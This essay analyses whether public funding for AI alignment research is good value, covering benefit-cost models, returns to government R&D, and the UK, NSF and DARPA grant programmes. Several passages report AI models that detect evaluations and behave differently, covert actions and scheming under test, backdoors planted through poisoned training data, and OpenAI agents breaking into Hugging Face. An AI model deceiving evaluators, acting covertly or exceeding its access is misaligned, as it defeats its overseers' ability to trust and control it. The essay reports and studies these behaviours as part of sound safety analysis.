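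They deliberately chose cautious values. With a cut of 0.5 points, which they think more likely, the ratio rises above 5, and with a more typical value of life and discount rate it exceeds 20. They also count only the benefits to Americans, although preventing a global catastrophe would protect people elsewhere too. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so a government can accept the argument without caring about distant generations.

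The weak point is the estimate that the package would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains the claim clearly but gives no new evidence for it. AI safety and governance would also get a very small part of the money, up to $10 billion. Most of the rest would go on biological threats, for which they have better evidence. They can show, for instance, that the pandemic measures are worth buying just to prevent another Covid-19, but they have no similar argument for the AI spending. At their cautious values, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000, but officials would have to guess whether it does.

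A reader responding to *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an online post about Jones's paper, objected to valuing a life at $10 million because charities in poor countries can save one for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less, and with far more certainty. This is a good argument about where a donor should give, but it is too broad an objection to public spending on alignment, since it would also rule out crash barriers on the A21. It seems fair to judge an alignment fund by the same standard as a road.

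### How much safety the money buys

All these calculations need an estimate of how much an extra pound of research reduces the risk. Cotton-Barratt tried to estimate this for problems so unfamiliar that nobody knows even roughly how hard they are. According to his overview of the work, he first presented the approach at a conference in Oxford in July 2014, with fusion power as one of his examples.

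Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has some fixed but unknown difficulty, and that researchers solve it once total spending reaches that level. If we don't know whether the answer will cost £1 billion or £1 trillion, it is natural to treat each doubling in between as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Let *x* be the least the solution could plausibly cost and *y* the most. The chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is then:

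$$P(z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

There are about ten doublings between £1 billion and £1 trillion, so each adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. Going from £1 billion to £2 billion raises it as much as going from £500 billion to £1 trillion. When researchers have already spent *z* without success, the chance that one more pound succeeds is 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)). Money therefore does the most good in a field where people have spent little.

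To turn this into a return, Cotton-Barratt combines it with the idea that money brings a discovery forward. If a solution would be worth *B* a year, the field spends *R* a year, and there is a probability *p* of success before total spending reaches *y*, the benefit of an extra pound is roughly:

$$\frac{B}{R} \times \frac{p}{\ln(y/z)}$$

For fusion, he assumed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The formula then gives a return of $22 for every dollar. A bad guess about the difficulty has a limited effect on this estimate, because *y* appears only inside a logarithm. If the upper limit for fusion were 10,000 times past spending instead of 100 times, the return would fall only by half.

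The formula also gives a figure for the UK's fund, though some of the inputs here are invented. Suppose the world has spent £2 billion on alignment so far, that solving it could plausibly cost up to 1,000 times as much, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of success within that limit. An extra £27 million then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being the money that solves the problem. If the risk without a solution is 1 per cent, the fund lowers it by about 0.001 percentage points, and the benefit-cost ratio is about 60.

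Jones's curve gives a much lower ratio, about 0.2. This assumes, as before, that the risk is 1 per cent and that money can remove at most half of it, and it takes British GDP as about £3 trillion. The fund then cuts the risk by only 3 in 100 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 300, even though they use the same risk and the same value of life. Cotton-Barratt measures the £27 million against the small amount spent on the problem so far, while Jones measures it against the whole economy. Cotton-Barratt's approach seems more realistic for a small early fund, because the first researchers in a field can usually pick the easiest problems. But that is a judgement about research in general, and nobody has observed it in alignment.

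Cotton-Barratt's assumptions also fit alignment imperfectly. Commenters on *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked whether progress in technology is really all or nothing, and whether any set of solved problems follows the pattern he assumed. Much of alignment looks like gradual improvement, and a method that works on one generation of models may need replacing for the next. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that some problems, such as teleportation, may have no solution, and that returns to other work grow in line with spending. Cotton-Barratt allows for the first case through *p*, but *p* becomes another number to guess.

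Timing may be a more serious difficulty. The fusion calculation treats a late solution as a smaller benefit, but a method for controlling dangerous AI systems would be worth very little if it arrived after the catastrophe. The value of gaining ten days therefore depends on when the danger comes. If the yearly risk is constant until the solution arrives and zero afterwards, gaining ten days repays £27 million whenever that risk is above about 6 in a million. If the danger arrives all at once with a particular model, ten days could decide whether the catastrophe is prevented, or make no difference.

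A fund pays for many projects, and none of them needs to solve alignment alone. Cotton-Barratt argues that a field made up of many separate problems will also show logarithmic returns, since researchers finish the easy ones first. He makes an exception for fields where one discovery is worth far more than the rest, and alignment could be such a field. If most of the benefit comes from one method that works on systems more capable than people, a fund could pay for hundreds of useful papers and still miss most of it.

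Few people have tried to estimate these quantities for alignment itself. The Global Priorities Project proposed a model of what extra money for AI safety would achieve, and described estimating the inputs as a major part of the work. Ten years later, a contributor to the discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025) knew of only one set of cost-effectiveness models, from 2021. The contributor wrote that anyone making such an estimate would have to invent the inputs, that readers would disagree about them, and that changing them would radically change the results. The contributor still thought people should make more of these estimates, which seems right, because assessors who write down their guesses can at least see where they disagree.

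### What public research has returned

Governments could avoid guessing at individual projects by relying on the record of public research as a whole, which is very good. The best recent evidence comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023). Fieldhouse and Mertens searched the history of research budgets at five American agencies since the Second World War for large changes that had little to do with the state of the economy, then followed business productivity for up to 15 years after each one. They left out changes tied to the economy because Congress may spend more on research when times are good, and productivity would then rise for other reasons.

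Fieldhouse and Mertens find that more government money for non-defence research raised US productivity, with the effect becoming clear between eight and 15 years later. They put the return at 140 to 210 per cent, which means that an extra dollar of publicly funded knowledge adds $1.40 to $2.10 to the country's output each year. Knowledge loses about 16 per cent of its value a year as it goes out of date, but the return is still very high after allowing for that. The Congressional Budget Office's figure for public infrastructure is 12.4 per cent before depreciation. Fieldhouse and Mertens conclude that the US has put too much of its public capital into things like roads and too little into research.

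The main estimate, a return of 171 per cent, is uncertain, with a range from 107 to 222 per cent. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out changes to NASA's budget, which account for most of the increases in funding, the central estimate barely changes but the range widens to between 62 and 401 per cent. Other studies also find positive returns, though lower ones. Fieldhouse and Mertens report in their 2025 paper that one study put the return to all American research at 67 per cent and another put the return to private research at 55 per cent. A higher return for public research is plausible, because governments fund far more basic science and other firms can use the results.

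They also found that private companies spent slightly more on research after the government did, so public money does not seem to have replaced private money on average. This additionality may not hold in AI, because AI companies are unusually rich and already employ many of the researchers a government would want to fund.

The 140 to 210 per cent return does not apply to an alignment fund. The most basic reason is that it measures business productivity. An alignment project that prevented a disaster would leave productivity where it was, so it would appear to have returned nothing. A project that failed at safety but accidentally made AI models more useful, a side effect that alignment funders worry about, would appear to be a success.

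The average also covers very different kinds of research, from cancer biology to the Moon landings. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* warns that a good result for one programme may not represent public research as a whole. Likewise, a good average may not apply to any one programme. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not find a reliable return for defence research, which is a concern for alignment because DARPA, a defence agency, is one of its public funders. Their figures describe the whole period since the war, and they say future returns may well differ. A delay of eight to 15 years may be too long for alignment if AI keeps developing at its present speed.

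The record does support patience. Many good research programmes would have looked like failures if judged after three years, and a government that waits for proof of a return before funding alignment research would probably fund it too late to be useful.

### Why test scores can mislead

Because funders can't measure the real benefit, they usually measure a proxy instead. The obvious choice is a safety benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks on which researchers score a model's behaviour. A higher score isn't valuable in itself, unlike the shorter journeys a road is built to provide, even though both look like measurable improvements.

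Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave dozens of models a single score for general capability, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with their scores on safety benchmarks. On many of these benchmarks, more capable models scored better. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model with more knowledge will make fewer such mistakes, whether or not anyone has worked on its honesty. But on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models did worse, because they had more of the information they ought not to reveal.

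A funder who pays for higher scores on a benchmark like TruthfulQA is likely to get them, because scores rise as companies make models more capable. That would have happened without the grant, so the grant's additionality is close to zero. Evaluators can partly correct for this by asking whether a model is safer than others of the same capability. This comparison needs repeating with each generation of models, because a benchmark that tracked capability in 2024 may not do so today.

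A harder problem is that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The best models did far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. This matters because models sometimes behave differently in tests than in real conversations.

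Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from their users. One model's rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across their tests. This would be an outstanding return if it held outside the tests, but some of the improvement may vanish once a model is doing real work. The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that believing so made them behave better. As models get better at recognising tests, good results will become weaker evidence of good behaviour, and an evaluator could see scores improve while the risk stayed the same or grew.

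Funders can design tests that are harder to fool. In TrojAI, an American intelligence research programme, organisers planted hidden flaws in models, so they knew the right answers when they scored teams on finding them. A good score is evidence that a team can find planted flaws, but a flaw that arises by accident in training may look quite different.

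## Grants to outside researchers: the UK's Alignment Project

Governments usually fund science by inviting proposals and paying for the ones that experts rate highest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, funds alignment the same way. Its Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. AISI relies on reviewers' opinions of each proposal because it has no forecast of benefits like the one for the A21.

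Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the project's funding with the £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The $12 million covers a much narrower category than the $168 million that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, reports for 2024.

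By February 2026, when AISI announced the first awards, the total had reached £27 million. AISI had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the funded projects came from eight countries. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000.

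### Who pays

Three governments contribute. Britain pays through AISI, ARIA and its main science funder, UK Research and Innovation. Canada takes part through its own safety institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), and Australia through a safety institute in its industry department. The philanthropic funders include Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) joined at the launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft followed in February.

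OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. AWS offered £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). AISI's February announcement gives a figure only for OpenAI's contribution, so it is unclear how much British taxpayers are paying. All the governments together contributed at most about £21.4 million. If officials count only that as the cost, the break-even cut in the chance of catastrophe falls from 1.6 to 1.3 in ten million, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the fund's effect.

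Pooling money makes sense for a public good because a joint fund gets several of the companies that benefit to pay something. It also saves each funder from finding and vetting projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives this as a reason for using the fund, since AISI already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI argues that its money therefore let AISI support more good projects. That is plausible, but OpenAI might have spent the same money on other outside research if the fund had not existed.

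### How AISI chose the projects

Applicants first sent in a short proposal. AISI's researchers judged whether it was relevant, feasible and innovative, whether it would produce something others could use, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to pass on all five counts, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its method and budget with help from an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor. Sponsors might favour projects they had worked on, so AISI kept them off the panel that assessed the final applications.

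Some of these criteria conflict. UK AISI's *How to apply* asks for work that goes beyond incremental improvements, but also for clearly defined outcomes and a realistic timetable. A theorist with a strange idea who can't say when it will produce results could easily fail on feasibility, although a public fund is one of the few possible sources of money for such work.

None of the criteria covers additionality. Applicants had to explain why they needed the money, but this is weak evidence because almost all applicants will say they need it. AISI could get much better evidence by following up the 41 shortlisted teams it turned down, much as the study of American energy grants looked at firms that narrowly missed out. The comparison would be imperfect because the winners were presumably somewhat stronger.

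Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after a team reports on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects public money but is harder on a small non-profit than on a university, because the non-profit may not have the cash to pay its staff before the grant money arrives. Teams can also get computing credits and regular advice from AISI's researchers. Teams own whatever they invent, and the fund gets a free licence to use it.

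Start-ups can instead get venture capital, which private investors provide in return for a stake in the company. This seems sensible, because research that can earn investors a return least needs a grant. However, AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funder, and that venture-funded projects might have commercially sensitive information to protect. Such secrecy would remove most of the public benefit.

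### What the money buys

UK AISI wants researchers to work out how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, and how to build one that does not try. Its *Our priority research areas* divides these questions into problems for different disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. The list starts with information theory and cryptography, followed by computational complexity theory and economics. When AISI introduced the agenda, it said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates. This should help with additionality, because other funders are less likely to pay for such work, though some of them may have had good reasons to pass it over.

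Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, illustrates why AISI wants people who have never trained a model. Complexity theorists have proved that a weak checker can sometimes verify the claims of a far more powerful prover by asking well-chosen questions, without redoing the prover's work. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the fund's advisers, helped found this line of research in the 1980s. A person overseeing a system more capable than any human is in a similar position to the weak checker, and researchers designed AI debate with these results in mind. However, the proofs apply only to precisely stated problems, and nobody has stated "do what people intend" that precisely.

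LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using a similar arrangement in a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it assesses claims without pursuing goals of its own. Another part tracks the source and trustworthiness of web text, to help the model separate fact from opinion and avoid picking up bad habits from human writing. The readable reasoning will help only if it determines the system's answers, which LawZero would have to demonstrate.

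Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. AISI states in its rules that it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and it describes the advisers' job as guiding the direction of the research, which need not involve choosing who receives grants. Still, AISI gave LawZero as the first example in its announcement without mentioning the connection. It should have explained how it handled the conflict.

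The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using mechanism design, the study of how to write rules, such as those for auctions, so that people pursuing their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. They are also using information design, the study of how to choose what each participant knows. A designer can make an AI system forget, which an employer cannot do with staff. An agent that cannot remember earlier tests, for instance, might find it harder to work out when it can misbehave unnoticed. AISI hopes the work will give developers and policymakers principled tools for governing AI agents, but someone will have to check that real agents behave as the theory assumes.

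At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Training uses an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach, and some solutions that score well rely on shortcuts. Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team hopes to use this to steer training towards aligned solutions.

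This project could also make AI more capable. The Stanford team will test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. AI companies would want those gains even if the change didn't make their models safer.

Other grants pay for experiments. Three group leaders at a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, are studying how models detect that they are being tested. This ability is one reason good test results are hard to trust. The grant will support five full-time researchers for two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026). The team plans to release benchmarks, methods for finding test awareness inside a model, recipes for building models that have it, and code for changing how models respond. If this works, evaluators could better understand how a model behaves when it believes its actions have real consequences.

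Bei Jiang, at the University of Alberta, is trying to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary testing to detect. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million requests. A tester would need about three million requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, but a service handling 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. Statisticians often deal with rare events by sampling heavily from the conditions where failure is most likely, then correcting for how unusual those conditions are. According to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Jiang will apply standard tools for rare events, which are underused in testing language models.

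Of the projects described here, Jiang's could do the most to make alignment research easier to appraise. If a new training method cut dangerous failures from one in a million to one in ten million, an official would have a figure comparable to the fall in collisions on the A21. The official would still not know the chance of a catastrophe, which may depend on a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for.

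CIFAR is funding three other Canadian projects. Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying what developers can do when a deployed model starts taking undesirable shortcuts or drifts from its original purpose. He will test whether further training can effectively correct the model, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where he and Jiang are fellows. Yonatan Kahn, at Toronto, will generate training data from simulated particle physics. He knows the true quantities behind the data, so he can check whether a model has learned them or has only found a pattern that happens to fit. Zhijing Jin, also at Toronto, is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together.

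Most of this work is probably unfinished. If the grants started when the winners announced them, the Canadian projects will run until at least February 2027 and the Tübingen project until early 2028, so it is too soon to judge them by their results.

### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI is paying about a fifth of the cost of research that could show its own products to be unsafe. Researchers who hope for another grant might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses a funder, and AISI might avoid topics the companies dislike. OpenAI says its money has no influence on the selection process, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant. Applications also closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its contribution, so the money is very unlikely to have shaped what researchers proposed.

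However, AISI's rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI says it has. Each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than AISI may set their own terms for a grant. Even if OpenAI has not used this freedom, another company could. Two of the fund's advisers also have ties to AI companies. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Many of the people who know most about alignment have such ties, so excluding them all would probably make the advice worse. It would be better for AISI to publish which funder paid for each project and whether that funder had scored it.

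Companies could also influence which questions outsiders work on. OpenAI argues that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while independent researchers can explore theory and unusual ideas. This division suits OpenAI because theorists don't need access to its unreleased models, but it also fairly describes who has the models and computing. AISI's agenda already included a lot of theory before OpenAI joined, although another AI company, Anthropic, was a partner from the start.

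The arrangement seems acceptable for a grant fund, as long as the companies have no say in which projects are funded and researchers are free to publish. It would be much harder to defend if the same money paid for AISI's testing of the companies' models.

### Small grants for an urgent problem

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under‑resourced challenges of our time" when the fund opened. Yet AISI recommended only four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for projects with other funders. Applicants pointed out that starting a project two weeks after signing left no time to hire anyone. AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their timetables, start later if they had to, and treat the recommended length as a guide. It does seem to have been flexible about length, because the two-year grant in Tübingen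 comes from its parent department.

The terms still limit what researchers can attempt. AISI will pay a PhD student to work on a project but will not fund a full four-year doctorate. It also excludes training costs because it expects teams to already have the skills they need. *The Alignment Project* invited applications from people just beginning to explore the field, but AISI warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of relevant work. The fund therefore probably does more to redirect established researchers than to train new ones. That is reasonable if the danger is a few years away, but it does little to increase the amount of money the field can spend usefully, known as its absorptive capacity.

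A good argument for small grants at this stage is that nobody knows which approach will work, and 60 teams from different disciplines are less likely than one large team to share a blind spot. A theorist mainly needs a salary and a few colleagues, so £450,000 can pay for a lot of theory. It would cover little of the work of a team that wanted to train large models, even with computing credits.

Small grants are less useful once a team has found something important, because developing the method would probably take far more than £1 million. Teams can ask AISI for more money, but it does not guarantee any. A promising result would therefore be of limited use unless AISI or a larger funder was ready to pay for the next stage.

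### What counts as success

AISI judges a project mainly by whether the team delivers what it promised. The project's sponsor typically holds monthly calls with the team and tracks progress against measures agreed in advance. At the end, the team reports on its findings, impact and outputs, which can be papers, code, simulations, experiments or prototypes. AISI then checks whether the team has met the agreed outcomes.

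If National Highways used the same test, it would check that the A21 had opened but not whether journeys were faster. AISI has a better reason for using it, because it has no equivalent of journey times to measure. The test also avoids paying people simply to raise benchmark scores. A team that shows convincingly that its idea does not work can still have done what it promised, and that finding could save other researchers years of work.

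Ministers would learn almost nothing about whether £27 million was well spent from the fact that 60 projects had been completed. AISI could learn more by checking a few years later whether AI developers had adopted any of the projects' methods and whether other researchers had built on them. Adoption would still be imperfect evidence, because companies also adopt methods that make their models more useful but not safer.

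### The missing second round

In February 2026, AISI said that applications for a second round would open that summer. But by mid-August, a notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grant schemes. The notice gives no reason. AISI may have wanted to see some results first, or it may have lacked the money.

The change is bad for the researchers AISI had encouraged. It had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise their proposals for a later round, and the 41 shortlisted teams it rejected had already spent weeks improving theirs with its help. Interruptions also do more damage to research than to roads. The A21 will carry traffic for decades with routine maintenance, but a research team may break up when its grant ends, and some of its members may join AI companies.

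AISI's other grant schemes have been smaller. The first, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, dealt mostly with the effects of AI on places such as hospitals, courts and telecoms networks. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 winners from more than 300 applications, each with up to £200,000. Those grants total at most £4 million, about a seventh of what the Alignment Project had to spend. One Oxford project, on how AI systems should make hard choices, comes close to alignment. When the government announced the scheme, it said the most promising proposals would become longer-term projects and could receive more money, Computer Weekly reported. In March 2025, AISI opened a Challenge Fund for research on AI security, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, applicants had to propose research that would not otherwise happen, a condition missing from the Alignment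 Project's criteria.

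## Grants to American universities: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and AI Forge

The American government invited universities to apply for AI safety research funding more than two years before the UK opened its Alignment Project. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Researchers proposed their own projects and other scientists reviewed them, so the programme relied on scientists to know which questions were worth asking. In June 2026 NSF and DARPA launched AI Forge, which relies instead on the organisations that would use the answers. AI companies and defence agencies had agreed a list of problems before the programme launched.

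### What NSF asked for

NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, on about nine grants a year. Smaller grants paid up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave NSF $5 million for the programme. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an online announcement, the programme followed a year of negotiation and the foundation's support was essential. If so, $5 million of private money led NSF to commit up to $15 million of public money, although NSF would presumably have spent that money on other research.

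A learning-enabled system has a component that learns from data, so the term covers chatbots as well as self-driving cars. Developers usually test such a component on a fixed set of examples, which is weak evidence of how it will behave in untested conditions. NSF wanted stronger evidence. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) required applicants to state in plain English what safety would mean for the whole system and under which conditions it would hold. Applicants also had to propose a technique for measuring how far the system met that standard, and a plan for testing the technique. NSF said it would return incomplete proposals without review. Proposals for larger grants had to include experiments on a real system.

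A team studying warehouse robots might define safety as fewer than one collision with a person per million hours, assuming that the floor is dry and nobody runs. It could then build a monitor that stops the robot when sensor readings indicate a wet floor or a running person, and test the monitor in simulation and on a real robot. An official could judge this project almost as easily as a road junction, because the team has said in advance that the collision rate should fall.

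Such a proposal is much harder to write about a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use one or define "do what people intend" as precisely as a collision. NSF did want work on these models. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives," a fair description of misalignment, among the failures that concerned it, and it accepted definitions of safety based on experiments as well as mathematical ones. Still, the rules probably favored people who study robots and vehicles.

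NSF also refused to fund work that would make systems safer mainly by raising their accuracy on standard tasks. This rule is sensible because companies will pay for accuracy anyway. However, one commenter on the online announcement pointed out that a researcher could still propose a tool for understanding models that turned out to improve their capabilities more than their safety. NSF excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers too, a topic that later became one of AI Forge's main themes.

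### The first eleven projects

In the first round NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. One of them, CRASH at the University of Virginia, deals with self-driving cars. A car can travel a very long way without meeting the unusual combination of events that would make its software fail. The team is building a system that generates rare but realistic situations, finds the ones the software cannot handle, and improves the software so that it does not fail in the same way again.

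A team at Harvard is working on generative AI, including systems like ChatGPT. They want to develop checks and fail-safes for models in use, with mathematical assurances that a model will not stray from its intended behaviour. Their aim is much closer to alignment as AISI understands it, but like AISI's theorists, they have trouble defining intended behaviour exactly.

Only one other project, shared by the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois, is clearly about generative AI. Most of the remaining nine concern robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for making trained systems safer. Some of these could still help with alignment. For example, researchers at Princeton are developing a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. Developers might want something similar for an AI agent that works with software.

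NSF planned to spend another $10 million after a second deadline in January 2024, and has since archived the call for proposals. Some teams from the first round may still be working in 2027, because the larger grants can last four years.

NSF would consider the programme a success if developers of future systems could explain, with rigorous evidence, why those systems were safe to use in unpredictable environments. This ambitious goal is better than counting papers, but meeting it depends on companies that NSF does not fund. OpenAI could not meet it in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it would be unfair to blame a few university teams for that. If developers did meet the goal, it would also be hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to NSF.

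### Would academics just relabel their work?

Some people who cared about AI safety had not wanted NSF involved at all. But in January 2022, *Action* (Murphy, 2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, to help persuade NSF to make AI safety a topic in a different programme, the Convergence Accelerator. A group of researchers had lobbied in the same way for disinformation to be a topic, and NSF had put $9 million into research on it.

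A commenter called Larks replied that NSF might fund work called "AI safety" that had little to do with the real problem. NSF's reviewers could have impressive qualifications without understanding the subject, and they took more than six months to decide. The best safety researchers could get money faster from foundations, which were struggling to find enough good applicants. NSF's money would then go to established academics in neighbouring fields, who would relabel their existing work as safety research.

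Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, went further and thought NSF's involvement would probably do harm. He had spoken to several people in the field who had accepted government money, and believed they all regretted it because it had distorted their research. He gave nanotechnology as an example of a field that funders like NSF had derailed, but called his comment a very rough outline and did not explain how this had happened. In the usual account, the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" for machines that would build things atom by atom, and chemists and materials scientists then applied it to their existing work once federal money was available.

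Murphy accepted that some money would be wasted but thought the good research would be worth it. Murphy added that the surplus of private money might not last, and that a federal strategy document already discussed badly specified goals and long-term alignment, which suggested that officials were less ignorant than critics feared. Murphy also suggested asking NSF to fund only a narrow subject, such as research that traces how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Most alignment researchers agreed that this was useful, and such concrete work would be less likely to drift off topic. Larks was not persuaded, because the NSF programme under discussion was worth only $12.5 million and existing donors could easily fund any good proposals it attracted.

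The projects NSF later funded under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems partly support Larks's view. Most of them look like continuations of established research on robotics and control engineering. But "relabelling" is a harsh word for this, because NSF had openly asked for work on such systems, and a one-paragraph description can't show whether a team changed direction to win the grant. It also isn't always bad for people from neighbouring fields to move in. AISI sought out complexity theorists and economists who had never worked on alignment. A funder could tell a real change of direction from a new label by asking applicants what they would do differently from their last grant.

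The nanotechnology comparison is weaker. We can't easily tell whether Drexler's machines would have worked with better funding, and researchers in other countries, who did not depend on American grants, have not built them either. A funder can also derail a field only if it pays for much of it. NSF's $10 million a year was about 6 per cent of what Coefficient alone committed to AI safety in 2024, so researchers who disliked NSF's priorities could ignore them. Habryka's evidence about regret would be more troubling if it held generally, but it comes from private conversations that nobody else can check.

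### From the AI Action Plan to fifteen challenges

AI Forge began with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the Trump administration recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, working with NSF and with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop for eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA, the participants agreed on the problems that became the programme's 15 research challenges, five for each theme.

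DARPA published the challenges on 1 June and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. It later reported that nearly 130 had responded. Under AI Forge, researchers could choose only among questions that companies and officials had already agreed on, whereas under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems they had chosen the questions themselves.

One of the interpretability challenges is to find what causes a model's decisions. Suppose a model that sorts satellite images flags a truck as hostile, and researchers notice a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever it does this. They can test whether the pattern causes the decision or merely accompanies it by suppressing the pattern and checking whether the decision changes. Academics have begun to do this in demonstrations, but DARPA wants methods robust enough for an operator to predict how a model will behave under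 stress, and to work out afterwards why it went wrong.

One robustness challenge deals with tampered training data. Companies train models on so much internet text that they probably can't check all of it, and a small, fixed number of malicious files may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. DARPA therefore asks researchers to assume that some of the data is bad. Researchers might limit how much any small part of the data can influence the model, or design tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even if nobody finds the files. They can measure their progress fairly well by planting backdoors themselves and counting how many their methods catch.

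The control theme covers ways to specify what an AI system should do, prevent or correct behaviour its operators did not intend, and keep people in charge as systems become more capable.

Much of this is alignment research, though it isn't called that, and it is meant for military users. A weapon that reliably does what its commander wants is aligned, but that may not reassure anyone else. The methods could still be useful elsewhere, because a backdoor works the same way in a civilian model as in a military one. A few challenges also aim to make AI more useful. One concerns systems that carry out scientific research. Another concerns models that keep learning while in use, where DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks.

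### How AI Forge chooses and pays

Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the programme through a forum that universities join. GovSignals, which runs the forum's website, describes the process in *About AI Forge*. Riverside Research sends members a call for proposals, and each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each winner. The winners have 12 months to do the work before demonstrating their results to the council.

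| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions | Researchers, within NSF's rules | AI companies and government agencies |
| Who judged proposals | Scientists reviewing for NSF | The Governing Council |
| Limit on proposals | One per researcher at each deadline | One per university |
| Largest budget | $1.5 million over four years | $1.5 million over one year, plus computing |
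| Defence against attackers | Excluded | One of three themes |

Each university is limited to one abstract, so university administrators do some of the choosing. A university with ten good alignment teams can enter only one of them, even though another university can enter a weak team if that is all it has. If a university sends several abstracts, the reviewers read only the first one that meets the rules. The limit keeps the competition small and spreads the chances around the country, but it is a poor way to find the best 20 ideas if several of them come from the same university.

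Project leaders must also be American citizens or permanent residents, though other foreign researchers can take part with government approval. This restriction is understandable in a defence programme, but it prevents some good people from leading a project.

At AI Forge's $1.5 million limit, a team gets four times as much per year as the holder of NSF's largest safety grant, and AI Forge provides computing separately. But the funding lasts only twelve months. In that time a PhD student would barely have started, and a theorist might have nothing to demonstrate. The timetable suits teams that already have a method and need money to try it on a larger scale. Teams can submit revised ideas in later rounds, which should come about every six months.

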